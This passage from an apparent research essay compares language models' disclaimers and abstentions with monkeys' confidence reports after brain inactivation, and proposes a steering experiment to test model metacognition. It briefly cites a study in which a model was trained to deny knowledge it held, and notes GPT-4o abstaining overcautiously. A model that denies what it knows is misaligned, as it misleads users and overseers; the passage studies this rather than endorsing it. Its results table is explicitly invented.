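Some of these entries are matters of judgement. The first two cases get "partly" for content because no single trial produced both an answer and a report of not knowing. The pulvinar monkeys' opt-outs probably tracked accuracy before the injection, since pulvinar activity was similarly weak when they opted out and when the display was ambiguous.

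For the first two kinds of model disclaimer, the entry for the cause is "partly" because steering shows that changing a model's internal activity can produce more abstentions or lower ratings, but it does not show that the same change causes the disclaimers users ordinarily see. In the experiment on secret knowledge, the cause is clear because the researchers trained the model to deny the knowledge. But that denial never varied with whether the model's advice was right, so there was no link to accuracy for the training to break.

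No kind of disclaimer meets all five conditions. The closest case is when a model declines to answer and then chooses correctly. This resembles the pulvinar result because neither rules out a shift in the response criterion.

### A response that fails to express what guides the choice

The case for comparing the two rests on their shared behaviour. A monkey without V1 uses a signal from its affected field to find a light, but mostly does not use it to report the light. GPT-4o withheld more of the answers it had chosen correctly than lucky guesses can explain. In both cases, information good enough to guide a choice does not reach a response that the subject learned to give. This description does not depend on whether either subject has experiences, or on any resemblance between a brain and a model.

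Some evidence also suggests that a model's disclaimers draw on information it had before it learned to disclaim. Ferrando and colleagues found their unknown-name pattern in a version of Gemma 2 that had not yet been trained for conversation, and the same pattern affected refusals in the conversational version. Later training seems to have connected a new response to an existing signal. Experimenters do something similar when they teach a monkey to express its confidence by choosing a coloured target. A response that depends on such a connection can fail while the signal and the answers remain intact.

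This argument justifies testing models with the methods used on monkeys. It does not show that the same kind of failure has occurred in both, because several different failures produce correct choices with poor reports.

### Learned wording and an undamaged system

A model can produce a disclaimer without assessing whether its own answer would be right. The developers of Gemma 2 included training examples that encouraged refusals, to reduce invented answers. A model could learn from such examples to write "I don't have access to that information" after certain names or kinds of question. The results on familiar names suggest that at least some refusals work roughly like this.

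A more serious problem for the comparison is that the models have not been damaged. Middlebrooks and Sommer's two monkeys, whose brains were intact, bet low after 29 per cent of their correct answers. Those bets show only that an intact animal's confidence is imperfect or that its threshold for a high bet is fairly strict, and nobody takes them as a sign that the animals had lost the ability to monitor themselves. The same applies to a model that withholds correct answers in ordinary use. The inactivation studies are informative because the reports changed relative to the same animal's earlier reports, whereas an ordinary disclaimer has no such baseline.

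The training that turns a text predictor into a conversational model is less selective than silencing one brain area, because it changes how the model answers as well as how it disclaims. Comparing the model before and after this training is therefore a poor match for the monkey experiments.

### The monkeys' reports were trained too

Defenders of the comparison can correctly reply that experimenters also had to train the monkeys, over thousands of trials, before a coloured target meant anything to them, so training alone does not disqualify a model's disclaimer. But the monkey's reward for a bet depended on whether its own answer on that trial was right, whereas a model that learns by copying sample refusals gets no such feedback, unless the developers chose the samples according to which questions that particular model gets wrong.

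Models can receive training that is closer to the monkeys'. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to report whether it knows an answer, and scores these reports by how well they separate its correct answers from its errors. Before this training, the models' confidence scores predicted accuracy only weakly. Afterwards, the scores separated correct answers from errors better in all the model sizes tested. The training used only yes-or-no reports, but a continuous measure of confidence also improved. A comparable result in monkeys would be an animal trained to bet that also waited longer after correct answers.

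A model trained this way might still base its reports on an outward cue, such as a question's subject, because questions on some subjects tend to be hard. As with the monkeys, researchers can check this by comparing the reports that follow correct answers and errors on questions of equal difficulty. If the reports still track accuracy, the objection about learned wording is much weaker. The objection that nothing was damaged remains, and only an intervention on such a model could answer it.

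### A test that would separate the cases

Researchers could combine existing methods. They would mainly need the model to answer every question during the intervention, including those it would otherwise decline.

1. Ask the model 1,000 questions with four options each and no way to decline.
2. Ask the same questions with an "I don't know" option, under the payoffs from the earlier scoring example, in which an error costs zero, one or three points.
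3. Repeat both steps while steering the model, and again with a random pattern of the same strength as a sham.
4. Compute φ before and during the intervention from two facts about each question: whether the answer in the first step was right, and whether the model declined in the second.

The researchers would first have to check that the model responds to the payoffs. With one set of instructions, Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold in the instructions reached 80 per cent, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 other wordings and used the most effective one. GPT-4o responded to the instructions but was overcautious. With an instructed threshold of 46 per cent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer even when its estimated chance of being right was 80 per cent.

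A payoff described in a prompt is only an instruction. To give the model's reports consequences like those in the monkey experiments, the researchers would need to train the model with these points before they intervene.

Varying the payoffs also helps to rule out a change of criterion. For each payoff, researchers can plot the share of right answers that the model gives against the share of wrong answers that it gives. As in Yoshida and Isa's test, added caution would only move the points along the curve. Damage to the link between disclaimers and accuracy would lower the curve towards the diagonal, where the two shares are equal.

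It is also easier to show in models than in monkeys that performance did not change. Suppose steering turns 5 per cent of answers from right to wrong and another 5 per cent from wrong to right. With 1,000 questions, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy is about ±1.6 percentage points, so the experiment could pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. A single session with a monkey working for juice could hardly provide such precision.

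The next table gives invented results for the 1,000 questions. For the φ values, answering counts as a high bet and declining as a low one.

| Result | Right answers without the option | Questions declined with it | Accuracy on the rest | φ | Closest monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 600 | 400 | 75% | 0.38 | Intact |
| Declines rise and still track errors | 600 | 705 | 85% | 0.33 | Pulvinar silenced |
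| Declines no longer track errors | 600 | 400 | 60% | 0 | Area 9 silenced |
| Answers get worse and declines rise | 400 | 600 | 55% | 0.25 | Lateral geniculate nucleus silenced |

The match with the pulvinar monkeys is provisional, because nobody has shown how well those monkeys' opt-outs tracked accuracy after the injection. A convincing match with the area 9 monkeys would also require an intervention on the model that is as selective as the area 9 injection. It should lower φ for one kind of question and leave it unchanged for others that use the same options and payoffs.

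The small drop in φ in the second row comes from the higher number of declined questions. If the test had two options per question, researchers could also compute meta-d′/d′. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-d′ for AI systems. The test should also include a separate bet after each answer. If the intervention raises the number of declined questions but does not affect these bets, it probably made the model less inclined to choose an answer over the fifth option without changing its confidence.

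Comparing a model with the monkeys without V1 requires a different version of the test, because the monkeys' "no light" response was not a confidence report. The counterpart of a blank trial is a question about something invented, such as a singer who never existed, and the correct response is "no such person". A model would match these monkeys if, after an intervention, it still picked the right facts about real singers from a list but responded "no such person" when that option was available. It should also still tell real athletes from invented ones, just as the monkeys still reported lights in the normal field.

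To rule out caution as the explanation, the researchers would vary the share of invented singers and check whether the model had become worse at distinguishing real singers from invented ones than its choices from the list predict. The unknown-name pattern that Ferrando and colleagues found is an obvious target for such an intervention, but only at a strength that leaves the model able to retrieve the facts.
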